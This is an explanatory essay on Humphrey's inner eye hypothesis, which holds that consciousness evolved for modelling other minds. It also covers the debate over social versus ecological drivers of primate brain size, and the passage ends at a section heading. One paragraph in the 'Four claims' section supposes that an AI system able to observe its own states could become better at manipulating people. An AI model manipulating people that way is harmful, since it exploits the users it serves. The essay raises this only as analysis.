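# The inner eye hypothesis: consciousness as a tool for modeling other minds

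## What is the inner eye hypothesis?

The inner eye hypothesis is a proposal about why consciousness evolved, developed by the English psychologist Nicholas Humphrey between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Humphrey argues that an animal in a complex social group has to predict what its companions will do, but cannot see the causes of their behaviour, such as hunger, fear or a plan. It can observe some of these causes in itself. For example, it feels hungry and finds itself looking for food. If other members of its species work in much the same way, it can use what it learns about itself as a model for explaining and predicting their behaviour. Humphrey claims that consciousness is this ability to observe one's own mind, and that natural selection favoured it because the animals that had it were better at understanding one another.

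The name comes from a comparison with the sense organs. In *The Uses of Consciousness*, Humphrey (1987) asked his audience to imagine an intelligent animal or machine whose brain takes in information and issues commands but has no picture of its own activity. He then added another sense organ, the inner eye, which observes the brain itself. It presents a state of the brain as hunger or jealousy, without showing the nerve cells, because, Humphrey argued, only a description in psychological terms helps us understand other people.

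### Where the idea came from

Humphrey began by studying vision in the laboratory. As a doctoral student at Cambridge, he worked with Helen, a rhesus monkey who appeared to be completely blind after his supervisor, Lawrence Weiskrantz, had removed her primary visual cortex. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) recalls that he sat and played with her, offering treats whenever she tried to use her eyes, and that seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. He still suspected that she had no visual sensations and doubted that she could see. Weiskrantz then turned to a human patient, DB, who had lost half his field of vision after brain surgery, and asked him to guess what was in the blind half. DB protested that he saw nothing there, yet he could guess where an object was and what shape it had. Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight.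 Some researchers think it is only degraded conscious vision, but Humphrey took it to show that much of seeing can happen without the experience of seeing. If so, it is fair to ask what the experience adds.

Humphrey's interest in social life came from fieldwork. He spent three months of 1971 at the camp in Rwanda where Dian Fossey studied mountain gorillas, according to the publisher's description of *The Inner Eye* on Hive. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) wrote that the gorillas seemed to lead the simplest life of any animal in the forest, with plenty of food and few predators, although apes in laboratories had proved to be impressive reasoners. To explain why an animal with such an easy life would need to be so clever, he proposed that the hard problems in an ape's life come from dealing with other apes.

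### Two hypotheses that often pass for one

Humphrey proposed in a 1976 essay that the demands of group life, more than those of food or tools, drove the evolution of primate intelligence. This is the social intelligence hypothesis, and many accounts of his work confuse it with the inner eye hypothesis. The essay defined intelligence as changing one's behaviour on the basis of valid inference from evidence, and it made no proposal about what consciousness is for. Yet the short biography in Closer To Truth's *Nicholas Humphrey* lists intelligence and consciousness together as possible products of social life, then turns immediately to the 1976 essay. The blurb on Readings' page for *The Inner Eye* would likewise lead a reader to conclude that the inner eye is a theory of how intelligence evolved.

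Humphrey added the claim about consciousness later, in "Nature's Psychologists", a paper for a Cambridge symposium in January 1978 that Josephson and Ramachandran (1980) printed in *Consciousness and the Physical World*. He had decided that he did not take his own case seriously enough in his earlier essay: "intelligence alone is not enough". He argued that a social animal also needs suitable concepts for thinking about behaviour, and that introspection supplies them. In *Consciousness*, a magazine article subtitled "a just-so story", Humphrey (1982) wrote of seeing into his own mind "as if with an inner eye". He followed it with a book, *Consciousness Regained*, in 1983, and with a television series and a book, both called *The Inner Eye*, in 1986. His 1987 lecture at the American Museum of Natural History in New York is probably the best short statement of the idea.

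Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Group life might have made primates clever without giving consciousness a function. The ancestors in the 1982 story are clever and unconscious, and they get by for millions of years by watching what others do and looking for patterns. Or perhaps brains grew to help primates find fruit, and self-observation turned out to be useful for dealing with companions anyway. So a finding that sociable species have larger brains would be very weak evidence about what consciousness is for.

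Humphrey's view of which animals are conscious changed over time. In 1978 he thought wolves, chimpanzees and elephants probably were, and frogs, snails and codfish probably were not. In 1982 he was not convinced that any other species had evolved in the same way as ours. In 1987 he allowed that there was some evidence of consciousness in the great apes and put dogs "on the edge of it". Throughout, he reasoned that an animal that has no need to do psychology has no use for consciousness.

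Humphrey later decided that the hypothesis did not explain feelings themselves. McGinn, in *Getting the wiggle into the act*, a review of Humphrey's 1992 book *A History of the Mind*, quotes his admission that the earlier work "came in at too high a level". It had dealt with reflection on one's own states but left the states themselves, such as pains and tickles, unexplained. Humphrey (2008) was blunter in *The hardness of the problem of consciousness*, where he wrote that he had once believed "thoughts about thoughts" could account for the felt redness of red, but had come to see that idea as empty. He still holds a similar view of what feelings are for. In *Observation is all we have*, a February 2026 interview in New Philosopher, he says that our minds exist to give us access to other people's minds, and that social life drove the evolution of felt experience.

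### Precursors and neighbours

The inference behind the hypothesis is much older than Humphrey. In the 1982 article he quotes Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people's thoughts and passions are alike, so anyone who looks into himself and considers what he does when he hopes or fears will know what others think and feel on similar occasions. Philosophers call this inference by analogy. The paper *Brain and self* gives its form: another person shows behaviour X, in my own case X goes with mental state M, therefore the other person is in M. Philosophers usually worry about whether such an inference can justify the belief that other people have minds. Humphrey added the biological point that an animal could benefit from the inference as long as it yielded good predictions, whether or not it would satisfy a philosopher.

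One can also reject the inner eye and still believe that consciousness has a social origin. At the 1978 symposium the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that people are conscious only in real or imagined exchanges with others, and that they seek company in order to stay conscious. Humphrey replied that people would try to form groups even without consciousness, but that the groups would fall apart because their members would not understand one another. More recently Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, traced the first feelings to animals of the Cambrian period, some 530 million years ago, which had to keep track of companions whose movements had become hard to predict. In their account, which is close to the reverse of Humphrey's, consciousness first served to predict others and turned towards the self only later, possibly much later.

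### What the terms mean

In Humphrey's early usage, which he spelled out in 1978, a person's conscious experience is the set of feelings available to introspection at a given time, including sensations, emotions, desires and intentions. Someone who opens the larder and can say that she feels hungry is conscious of her hunger. A person can be wide awake and still not be conscious of what he is doing. Humphrey's example, borrowed from the French philosopher Denis Diderot, is a harpsichordist who chats with a neighbour while his fingers go on playing without a mistake.

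Phenomenal consciousness is a different notion. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that *The View From Inside* (Lewis, 2026) quotes. One of Lewis's examples is the tang of a lemon. A state is phenomenally conscious if it has a feel, whether or not it is useful or anyone reports it. On most views, a teething baby feels pain even if she cannot reflect on it. The early Humphrey doubted that either kind of consciousness ever occurs without the other. In the discussion that Josephson and Ramachandran printed after his paper, he said he could imagine no reason to suppose that "raw" feelings ever exist in a creature that cannot reflect on them. This is a substantive claim that many people would deny.

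Introspection means learning about one's own current mental states in a way that other people cannot. A dental patient who keeps a straight face knows that the drill hurts, but the dentist has to ask. A man who infers that he must be hungry because he last ate five hours ago is not introspecting, because anyone who knew when he last ate could infer the same thing.

Mindreading, also called theory of mind, means attributing beliefs, desires, feelings or perceptions to others in order to explain or predict them. For example, a man stops on the pavement, pats his pockets and turns back. A passer-by who concludes that the man thinks he left his phone at home is mindreading.

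One way to model another mind is simulation, which means predicting it by running one's own mental processes as if in the other's situation. A chess player does this when she walks round to her opponent's side of the board and asks what she would play from there. She doesn't need to know how she chooses moves to do this. Humphrey's early proposal is a bit different, in that introspection gives a person a concept, such as jealousy, which the person then applies to someone else from the outside. When Barlow suggested that understanding others is more like imitating them, Humphrey answered that we can explain a man's crying by his pain without feeling any pain ourselves. His 2025 paper is closer to simulation, since he writes there of imagining ourselves in a fellow creature's place and modelling its feelings in our own minds.

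### Four claims

The case for the inner eye, as people usually present it, involves four claims:

1. Social life selected for intelligence. Primates became clever mainly because companions are harder to deal with than food or predators.
2. Observing oneself helps in predicting others. This needs the similarity premise, the assumption that other minds work enough like one's own for self-observation to be a guide to them.
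3. Consciousness evolved for that use. People count on their fingers, but fingers did not evolve for counting, so showing that self-observation is useful would not be enough to establish this.
4. Creatures that can observe their own minds understand others better than creatures that cannot and, on some readings, treat them better too.

Evidence that a creature understands others is not evidence that it treats them well, and Humphrey's writings give little support for assuming that one leads to the other. In 1976 he described sympathy, a tendency to make another's goals partly one's own, as something that tempers the selfishness of clever social animals, but he did not derive it from their cleverness. In the 1982 story, one of the newly conscious players who outdo their unconscious rivals is Iago, the villain of *Othello*, who uses his keen understanding of people to destroy them. In the 1987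 lecture, sympathy, compassion and trust arrive together with deviousness and double-crossing. Only the 2025 paper clearly connects self-awareness to better treatment of others. It proposes that creatures that begin to matter to themselves realise that others probably have selves too, and come to respect their worth. Humphrey offers this as a plausible story about our ancestors, without experimental evidence that self-awareness had this effect.

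Claim 4 is also the one that matters for artificial intelligence. If it holds for minds in general, an AI system that could observe its own states should understand people better and perhaps be more considerate towards them, which would be a reason to build such systems. If only the part about understanding holds, the same ability would make the system better at manipulating people.

Whether an AI system could be phenomenally conscious remains in dispute. Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agrees with them about current systems but thinks their case against future ones goes too far, while Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, criticises how sharply they separate intelligence from consciousness. Humphrey's early sense of "consciousness" gives us a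 more tractable question, which we can ask without settling that dispute. Does the system have access to its own states, and can it use that access to predict others?

There are two reasons to doubt that the answer for animals would carry over to AI. First, an AI system may work so differently from a human that introspection would teach it little about us. Second, Humphrey's argument for introspection depends on experience being limited. An animal in the wild, as he pointed out in 1978, can draw only on what it experiences and remembers in one short lifetime, so a shortcut to understanding others is very useful. A language model trained on an enormous body of human writing has much less need of that shortcut, and might learn to predict people quite well by the slow method Humphrey attributes to our unconscious ancestors.

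## Did social life drive the evolution of primate intelligence?

Social life probably played some part in the evolution of primate intelligence, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause. Most of the evidence is about brain size rather than intelligence, and the results depend on which species researchers include and how they measure brains.

### The 1976 argument

The gorillas' easy life puzzled Humphrey because natural selection tends to remove abilities that an animal doesn't need. Apes seemed to have more creative intelligence than they needed. By this he meant the ability to work out what will follow from a new combination of events, which he thought was much rarer than the ability to predict events from what happened in similar circumstances before. He had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem.

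Humphrey argued that chimpanzees learn to fish for termites with probes by trial and error or by copying, so their tool use does not undermine the social explanation of intelligence. The primatologist Geza Teleki tried termite fishing himself and concluded that nobody could work out in advance which probe to use or where to insert it. He did best when he imitated Leakey, an experienced chimpanzee. An animal that can copy a good technique does not have to invent one, so technology may even reduce the need for intelligence.

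To learn by copying, however, an ape has to live with others. Young apes need years of protection and older animals to learn from, so they live in groups of mixed ages, whose members all benefit from staying together but compete for food and mates. Each of them has to predict what the others will do, from evidence that is ambiguous and that changes as a result of its own actions. Humphrey compared this to chess. Like a chess opponent, and unlike a termite mound, the other apes adapt to whatever an ape does, so it has to think ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies.

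Humphrey then argued that this process would reinforce itself. If outwitting companions brings an animal more offspring, any heritable trait that helps will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer rivals. He called this an evolutionary ratchet and expected it to stop only when social life took up too much time, reasoning that an animal that socialises all morning has to be twice as productive in the afternoon. The ratchet is the best part of the argument because it explains how intelligence could rise well above any level that the physical environment demands. But it depends on clever animals having more offspring, which he assumed but did not show.

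The claim that apes lead easy lives is weaker. Humphrey wrote that the gorillas' food was easy to harvest "provided they knew where to find it". Remembering where food is and when it will be ripe might be a hard problem that an observer could easily miss. Most later rivals to his hypothesis start from this possibility.

In a postscript, Humphrey accepted that his thesis required a correlation across species between social complexity and individual intelligence. He named two cases that seemed to fit badly: wolves, which have complex societies but perhaps not the intelligence to match, and orangutans, which are intelligent but not very social. He added that such cases were easy to explain away because there was no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence. He wanted a laboratory test of social skill, possibly one in which the animal had to deal with a machine programmed by computer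 to respond like a partner. Most researchers who took up the idea instead measured brains and counted group members.

### Jolly, Byrne and Whiten

The same postscript credits the primatologist Alison Jolly, who had anticipated much of the argument in a 1966 paper in *Science*. Jolly had watched lemurs in Madagascar. They live in groups rather like those of monkeys but are much less ingenious with objects, so she concluded that social life came before primate intelligence and shaped it. She published this idea ten years before Humphrey, although many accounts begin with him.

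In their 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence*, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten presented a more competitive version of the idea, emphasising manipulation, deception and alliances against rivals. A monkey might, for example, give an alarm call when there is no predator, so that its companions run off and leave their food. Byrne and Nadia Corp reported in 2004 that primate species with a larger neocortex deceive one another more often. "Machiavellian" here refers to a hypothesis about evolution, not the manipulative personality that psychologists call by the same name. The hypothesis is also narrower than Humphrey's, because he thought the chief role of creative intellect was to hold society together.

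### Dunbar's correlation

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar turned the idea into something that researchers could test with numbers. He used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain, which has a large role in learning and reasoning) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. An animal with 60 cubic centimetres of neocortex and 30 of everything else has a ratio of 2. In 1992 he plotted this ratio against average group size for 38 genera of primates and found that the two rose together. His fitted line was

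log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ C

where N is group size and C is the neocortex ratio. Since both quantities are logarithms, the slope works as an exponent, and doubling the ratio multiplies the predicted group size by about ten. For humans, with a ratio of about 4.1, the line gives 148. Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His 'Number' Still Counts*, recalls that this seemed low to him, so he hurried to the library, where he found that hunter-gatherer communities number almost exactly 150. He named the proposed explanation the social brain hypothesis: primates evolved large brains because managing relationships in a stable group is mentally demanding.

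A regression of this kind treats each species or genus as a point and finds the line that passes closest to the points. Large animals have large brains whatever their social lives are like, so many researchers add body mass as a second predictor to test whether sociable species have larger brains than expected for their size, known as relative brain size. Related species also resemble each other because they inherited the same traits. Chimpanzees and bonobos both have big brains, but so did their common ancestor, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. Phylogenetic regression accounts for this by treating close relatives as likely to fall on the same side of the line.

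Neither correction shows which way the causation runs. The title of Dunbar's 1992 paper described neocortex size as a constraint on group size, meaning that a primate can maintain only as many relationships as its brain can handle. That could be true even if the brain first grew for some other reason.

### Fruit and home ranges

The main challenge came in 2017, when DeCasien, Williams and Higham analysed 144 species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien's account of the work, traces it to two earlier studies. One had found the largest brains in monogamous primates and the other in species where several males and several females live and mate together, yet both papers presented their results as support for the social brain hypothesis. In the larger sample, neither mating system nor group size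 predicted brain size once the team had allowed for body size, diet and ancestry. Diet did predict it, and fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more intelligence. It also provides more energy than leaves, so fruit-eaters may just be able to fuel bigger brains.

Later that year Powell, Isler and Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, tested whether such results depend on the data used. They ran the same analysis on two compilations of primate behaviour, each covering roughly a hundred species, with the same brain measurements. Their predictors were group size, diet, home range (the area the animals travel over), whether a species is active by day, and whether it lives on the ground. Home range appeared in all seven of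 the best models and group size in only two, but the results differed between the datasets and changed again when the team limited both to the same species. Group size became a clear predictor only when the team restricted the analysis to the species in a set of brain volumes that Heinz Stephan and colleagues had published in 1981. Much of the earlier support for the social brain hypothesis rests on that set.

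Body mass alone accounted for 77% of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73% in the other, which also left little for any of these predictors to explain. Adding all five raised the figures to 80% and 75%. Group size is also an unreliable measure, since groups within a single population of yellow baboons ranged from 8 to 44 members. Powell and her co-authors did not conclude that home range was the true cause. They said that social life might still have shaped primate cognition, but that researchers could no longer cite a robust correlation with group size as evidence.

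### A model in place of a correlation

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, avoided the problem of comparing species by building a mathematical model of human growth. A female in the model divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue lets her learn and remember skills, which help her get more energy by meeting four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. They used metabolic data to set how much energy brain tissue needs, varied the mix of challenges, and calculated how large a brain and body would evolve under each mix.

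The mix that best reproduced adult humans was about 60% solitary challenges against nature, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. It gave a brain of 1.28 kg, compared with a real average of about 1.31 kg for women. These percentages don't mean that social life accounts for 40% of human brain growth, since adding cooperative challenges made brains smaller in the model. Each partner could rely on the other's skills and grow a smaller brain herself.

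In the model, competition between individuals did not produce humans either. Under some assumptions, it led to larger brains but bodies that were too small. Under others, getting energy out of big-brained rivals became so difficult that growing a brain was not worthwhile, and females put their energy into breeding early. This is a problem for Humphrey's ratchet. He expected the arms race to end when intelligence became a burden, but in the model it often fails to produce a stable, large brain.

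The model has important gaps. It covers only humans and leaves out culture, as McElreath (2018) pointed out in *Sizing up human brain evolution*. González-Forero and Gardner themselves suspected that culture mattered a lot, because human-sized brains evolved in the model only when extra skill kept bringing large benefits as the young learned more, and teaching and language might have made that possible. Humphrey would probably have welcomed this, since in his account complex societies first arose as places for the young to learn. The model also represents the other player's cleverness only as a level of skill. Nobody in it has to work out what anyone else wants or is planning, which is the part of social life Humphrey thought was so demanding.

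### The replies, and the newest comparisons

In *Four errors and a fallacy*, Dunbar and his colleague Susanne Shultz answer their critics by blaming most of the dispute on conceptual errors. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022), Shultz and Dunbar pooled 44 published analyses and argued that the two camps had been measuring different things. Social measures correlated with the neocortex ratio in six out of six analyses, but with relative brain size in only seven out of fifteen. A leafy diet correlated with a small relative brain size in six out of seven, while ecological measures correlated with the neocortex ratio in one out of five. They think that the neocortex ratio and absolute brain size reflect an animal's capacity to process information. In their view, correcting for body size changes the question to whether a species can support a bigger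 brain than others of its size.

This explains a good deal of the disagreement. But the agreement of all six analyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often draw on the same brains, and Shultz and Dunbar advise caution for that reason. Also, large primates differ from small ones in many ways, and without a correction for body size, any of these differences could produce a correlation with absolute brain size.

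Dunbar gives the latest statement of the position in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026). He proposes that danger from predators favoured larger groups, which then favoured larger brains, with fruit supplying the energy. If so, DeCasien's and Powell's teams had found what limits brain growth but not what drives it. He compared 31 pairs of living primates and found that increases in brain size went with a reliance on large groups for defence, and that substantial growth required a diet with more fruit. However, he used living on the ground as a stand-in for danger from predators, and he took his brain data from Stephan's set. He chose that set because its brain and body weights come from the same animals, but that won't persuade anyone who doubts the sample. Powell's team had also objected that if fruit only supplies the brain's energy, diet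 should predict brain size better than home range does, and in their data it didn't.

Diet and social life may both have shaped primate brains. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the usual phylogenetic regressions assume that species adapt instantly to new conditions. They instead used a model in which brains evolve gradually towards the size that suits a species' circumstances. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation that body size had left unexplained. Leaf-eating was associated with smaller brains, and more complex mating systems generally with larger ones. Yet group size had a slightly negative effect. Doubling it would shrink the brain by 2.7% over the 73 million years of primate history that they modelled. The kind of relationships in a group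 may therefore matter more than the number of animals. That would fit Humphrey's hypothesis quite well, but it would make group size, which Dunbar favoured, a poor measure of social complexity.

Studies of other animals have not produced a consistent pattern. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) compared wild fish within species and supported the social brain hypothesis, though the difference might partly reflect how fish grow in company rather than selection. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for octopuses, squid and their relatives. Cephalopods are too distantly related to us to refute a hypothesis about primates, but they suggest that large brains can evolve without much social life. Among primates, dexterity is another rival explanation, since *Human dexterity and brains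 evolved hand in hand* (2025) links thumb length to brain size across 95 living and fossil species.

A few researchers have tested what animals can do, which is closer to what Humphrey asked for. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a 2025 review, reports that Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 567 animals of 36 species two tasks that required holding back an obvious but wrong response. Species with more varied diets did better, whatever their group size. The 2025 study *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* compared macaque species with relaxed and strict social hierarchies and found similar abilities to understand others. These results count against a simple link between social life and cognitive skill, although self-control is only one part of intelligence and macaques differ from each other much less than lemurs do from apes.

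### What a correlation with brain size can show

If Dunbar's correlation survives every correction, it would show that primates in larger groups tend to have proportionally more neocortex. Concluding that group life came first would also require evidence about timing. Shultz and Dunbar report that stable groups appeared when early primates became active by day, whereas tool use occurs in only a few lineages, most of them recent. This makes a social origin more plausible, but it doesn't rule out older demands such as finding fruit.

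It would be harder still to link the neocortex to a particular mental ability. Brain regions do different jobs and can evolve in opposite directions. In species that are active by day, for example, the visual areas are relatively large and the areas for smell relatively small, and a measure of total brain size hides both changes. Shultz and Dunbar also found that primates that deceive each other and form alliances tend to use tools and invent new behaviour. They infer that primate intelligence is largely general-purpose. If they are right, we cannot tell from its current uses what it first evolved for.

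None of this requires an animal to look inward. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs and a group of 50 contains 1,225, so a baboon in the larger group has far more to remember about who outranks whom and who helped whom. More neocortex might help simply by storing and sorting these facts. The baboon could then predict that a certain male will attack when a rival approaches his ally, without ever noticing its own anger or attributing any to him. Shultz and Dunbar write of the social and technical behaviours they tallied that "we actually have no idea what their cognitive bases are".

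Two species could have the same neocortex ratio and group size even if only one could introspect. A test of the inner eye hypothesis therefore has to compare individuals that are alike in intelligence and social experience but differ in their access to their own mental states, and see which predict others' behavior better.

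## How would looking inward help an animal predict others?

Humphrey did not set out the inner eye hypothesis as a formal argument, but his writings from 1978 to 1987 support the following reconstruction:

1. A social animal depends on its companions for almost everything it does, so it gains a great deal by predicting them.
2. Their behaviour has hidden causes, such as hunger, fear or jealousy.
3. An animal that only watched from outside would need more evidence to identify these causes than it could collect in one lifetime.
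4. Introspection shows the animal causes of this kind in itself, along with what brings them on and what they make it do.
5. Other members of its species work in much the same way. This is the similarity premise.

If all five are true, an animal that introspects should predict its companions better than an equally clever animal that doesn't, and natural selection should favour introspection.

### Hidden causes

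Psychologists call a hidden cause of this kind an intervening variable, because it links what happens to an animal with what the animal does. Suppose five things can make a baboon hungry, such as a missed meal or a long climb, and hunger can make it do four things, such as search for food or threaten a weaker animal. An observer without the idea of hunger has to learn 5 × 4 = 20 links between events and actions, while an observer who has it needs only 5 + 4 = 9. If a sixth cause of hunger turns up, the second observer has to learn only one new link to predict all four actions.

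Researchers who study chimpanzees disagree about how much the idea of a hidden mental state simplifies prediction. Fitzpatrick, in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, describes an experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for two pieces of food. The low-ranking animals preferred the piece that a barrier hid from the dominant. Tomasello and Call think that chimpanzees understand seeing, since otherwise they would need a different rule for each experiment of this kind. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk reply that a chimpanzee has to notice the barrier and the other animal's eyes anyway, so attributing sight to the other only adds a step. Both points seem right. An animal that has the idea of a hidden state still has to watch others, but the idea helps it apply what it has learned to a new situation.

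An observer can also arrive at an idea like hunger without looking inward, as experimental psychologists do. In his paper for the symposium volume edited by Josephson and Ramachandran, Humphrey argued that this takes enormous effort. To establish even hunger impartially, a psychologist has to record a vast range of circumstances and actions and then search statistically for the factors that connect them. He thought that in practice psychologists cheat by using intuition to decide what to record. They also have controlled experiments and a shared literature, which no wild animal has. He suggested that a rat that knew only what behaviourists (psychologists who avoid all talk of inner states) had discovered about rats would bungle every social encounter.

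This is the weakest step in the argument. Humphrey gave no estimate of how much evidence would be enough. Strict behaviourists made slow progress partly because they refused on principle to mention hidden states, but an unconscious animal would not be bound by that rule. Humphrey also asked his audience to imagine that Gregor Mendel could have seen his own genes while he was looking for a theory of inheritance. But Mendel found the basic rules without seeing any genes, although it took him years of breeding peas.

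Humphrey's comparison with codebreaking has a similar problem. He wrote that Michael Ventris could decipher Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece and Crete, because he guessed in advance that the language was Greek, just as a conscious person already knows the "language" of other people's behaviour. But Ventris long expected the language to be related to Etruscan, and recognised it as Greek only after working out much of the script from patterns in the signs.

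Animals could also have evolved to be born with the necessary ideas. Humphrey raised this possibility himself, comparing it to Noam Chomsky's proposal that children are born with a knowledge of grammar. An animal might be born expecting companions that have not eaten to look for food, just as it might be born expecting unsupported objects to fall. Humphrey found introspection a more attractive explanation but gave no evidence against innate knowledge. Introspection is therefore one way an animal could acquire these ideas, but he did not show that it is the only way or the most likely one.

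### The behaviourist and the introspectionist

In 1978 Humphrey wrote that without introspection the task of deciphering other people would be "quite beyond my powers". He made a weaker claim in his 1982 story, where he allowed that an unconscious animal could manage the task with enough time and luck, provided that no one else around could do it much better.

Humphrey described ancestors who took up hunting and gathering on the African savanna, by his reckoning at least three or four million years ago, and who depended on companions they also competed with. He imagined two kinds of people in this society. The behaviourist starts with no prior knowledge and, like his unconscious forebears, looks for patterns in what happens to himself and to others. The introspectionist has felt these connections in himself since childhood. Someone who knows that the fire in his own hearth sends smoke up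 the chimney can hardly help thinking of a fire when he sees smoke from the house across the road. In the same way, the introspectionist immediately thinks of hunger when he sees a neighbour looking in the larder.

The behaviourist in this story might eventually reach the same conclusion, but he loses because he takes longer. This version of the argument is easier to defend, since introspection only has to be faster than the alternative by enough to affect who leaves more offspring. But showing that it is that much faster would require quantitative evidence, which a story doesn't provide.

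The behaviourist can also learn from his own behaviour, which he has more chances to observe than anyone else's. Humphrey addressed this in 1978 by distinguishing two senses of self-observation. A physicist who carried a billiard ball in his pocket would know that ball best and might use it as his model for all the others, but he would learn about it the same way he would about any ball. Introspection is self-observation in a stronger sense, because it reveals something that nobody else can observe. The distinction matters for testing the hypothesis, because people who use themselves as a model for others might be relying only on familiarity with their own outward behaviour, which an unconscious animal could also have.

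### The glass kettle

Humphrey's clearest illustration came in reply to the philosopher Godfrey Vesey, who asked what a person could mean by saying that someone else is in pain if he had learned the word by naming his own pain. Humphrey imagined a world in which everyone owns a whistling kettle and needs to predict when kettles will whistle. The facts are puzzling from the outside. A kettle of cold water on the stove whistles within about five minutes, but sooner on top of a mountain and later if the water contains salt. A kettle of liquid nitrogen whistles without a stove, and a kettle of treacle never whistles at all. Every kettle is tin except one, which is glass. Its owner can see that the kettle whistles when the liquid boils, and that the liquid boils when the kettle is on the stove. She can now explain that her neighbours' kettles also whistle because the liquid inside them is boiling.

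Humphrey then pointed out that it doesn't matter what she sees through the glass. If the liquid had turned red instead of boiling, she could have explained the whistling by "reddening" and made the same predictions. The concept is useful because it connects the stove to the whistle in her explanation. If feelings work like this, two people's hunger could feel quite different and each could still use their own to predict what the other will do, as long as both kinds of hunger follow missed meals and lead people to get food.

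The method can therefore work even if the others are not conscious. Humphrey insisted on this because the first animal to introspect would have been a chance variant among unconscious companions, and would not have benefited from a method that required them to be conscious. He imagined an animal that had to predict how magnets move, and did so by supposing that a north pole wants to approach a south pole. The magnets have no desires, but the animal would still predict their movement correctly, because magnetic force moves them as desire moves the animal. Humphrey did not seriously doubt that other people are conscious.

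Introspection does not replace observation. In the kettle analogy, the owner of the glass kettle still has to look or listen to find out what is happening in her neighbour's kitchen. Barlow took Humphrey to mean that we find out about others by introspection. Humphrey corrected him, saying that we find out about them by watching and listening, and that introspection supplies the concepts that explain what we find. In the 1987 lecture, Humphrey applied such concepts to a painting by Ilya Repin, in which a man in a coat and dirty boots walks into a drawing room. He saw apprehension in the maid, disbelief in the younger woman and open pleasure in the boy, and guessed that a father had come home after his family had lost hope. On his account, he knew what disbelief was from his own life, but he could learn only from the woman's face that she felt it. He could not have learned by introspection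 that the man was a political prisoner whom the tsar's jailers had released.

Vesey rejected the kettle example. He argued that a concept is an ability, which humans exercise mainly by using words correctly, so no one can acquire a concept by looking at something, whether inside or outside themselves. This is a serious objection to an account of how people learn what "pain" means. It matters less for an animal without language, which benefits as long as its own experience of fear changes what it expects a frightened companion to do. The physicist Brian Josephson suggested a compromise in which concepts lie dormant in the nervous system until the right experience triggers them. Introspection would then have a smaller role than Humphrey gave it.

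### Why other minds have to be similar

Looking inward would mislead an animal about others whose minds worked differently from its own. In 1987, Humphrey imagined someone who responds to pain by wanting more of it, whereas he tries to stop his own. Humphrey's mind would be useless as a guide to that person's behaviour.

He dismissed this possibility on biological grounds. Humans have recent common ancestors and share more than 99.9% of their genes, so he expected their brains to work alike for the same reason that their kidneys do. He thought that two newborn babies could exchange brains without anyone noticing much difference. He also argued that having the same sort of mind as one's neighbours is useful in a way that having the same sort of kidney is not, because a person with a fundamentally different mind would misread everyone around him. If such different minds had ever arisen within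 one species, which he called "radical mental polymorphism", natural selection would soon have removed them.

The argument from common ancestry is stronger than the argument from selection against unusual minds. Such selection could begin only once people already used themselves as models, so it can't explain why minds were alike in the first place. The selection argument also omits a possible advantage of being unusual. A person whom others cannot read is hard to outwit, which should help in the competitive society Humphrey describes.

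Common ancestry makes it very likely that hunger and pain work in roughly the same way in all of us, and the earliest introspectors may have needed only that similarity. It is much weaker evidence about finer matters, such as what embarrasses a particular person. Storr (1983), in *Dreams and guesswork*, a review of Humphrey's first book on consciousness, compared the premise with what the game theorist Anatol Rapoport called the assumption of similarity, without which nobody could play chess. Storr also noted that, on Humphrey's own account, introspection fails when one sex tries to understand the other. Humphrey's exception was Tiresias, a figure from Greek legend who lived as both a man and a woman.

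### A simplified picture of the brain

Even if two animals had identical brains, an accurate picture of its own brain might not help one predict the other, because the picture could contain the wrong kind of information. Suppose a woman looked inward and learned that her speech depends on her left hemisphere, or that a certain nerve cell fires a hundred times a second when she sees a red light. These facts might be true of her brother too, but they would not help her understand why he had just slammed the door, which requires knowing about anger.

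Humphrey held that the inner eye gives a partial, "user-friendly" picture of the brain, much as a fuel gauge shows a driver that the tank is nearly empty but leaves out the chemistry of petrol. He assumed that many ways of describing the brain had evolved, possibly including a physiological one, and that natural selection had kept those that helped animals understand each other. He had no evidence that this happened, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since a simple signal of hunger could have evolved without a detailed picture before it.

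Natural selection could preserve introspection because it is useful, even if it gives an inaccurate picture of the mind. In the 1982 story, Humphrey claimed only a limited correspondence between the workings of the conscious mind and those of the brain. A person could therefore be wrong about why she did something and still predict others well, if they tend to act as her mistaken explanation implies.

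The simplification also brings Humphrey's view closer to the idea of an innate psychology, which he had passed over in 1978. If natural selection shaped the inner picture to fit the way companions behave, the picture already contains some knowledge about them. A child who experiences jealousy as one distinct feeling would have inherited a useful way of sorting behaviour before observing anyone.

### Play, hardship and dreams

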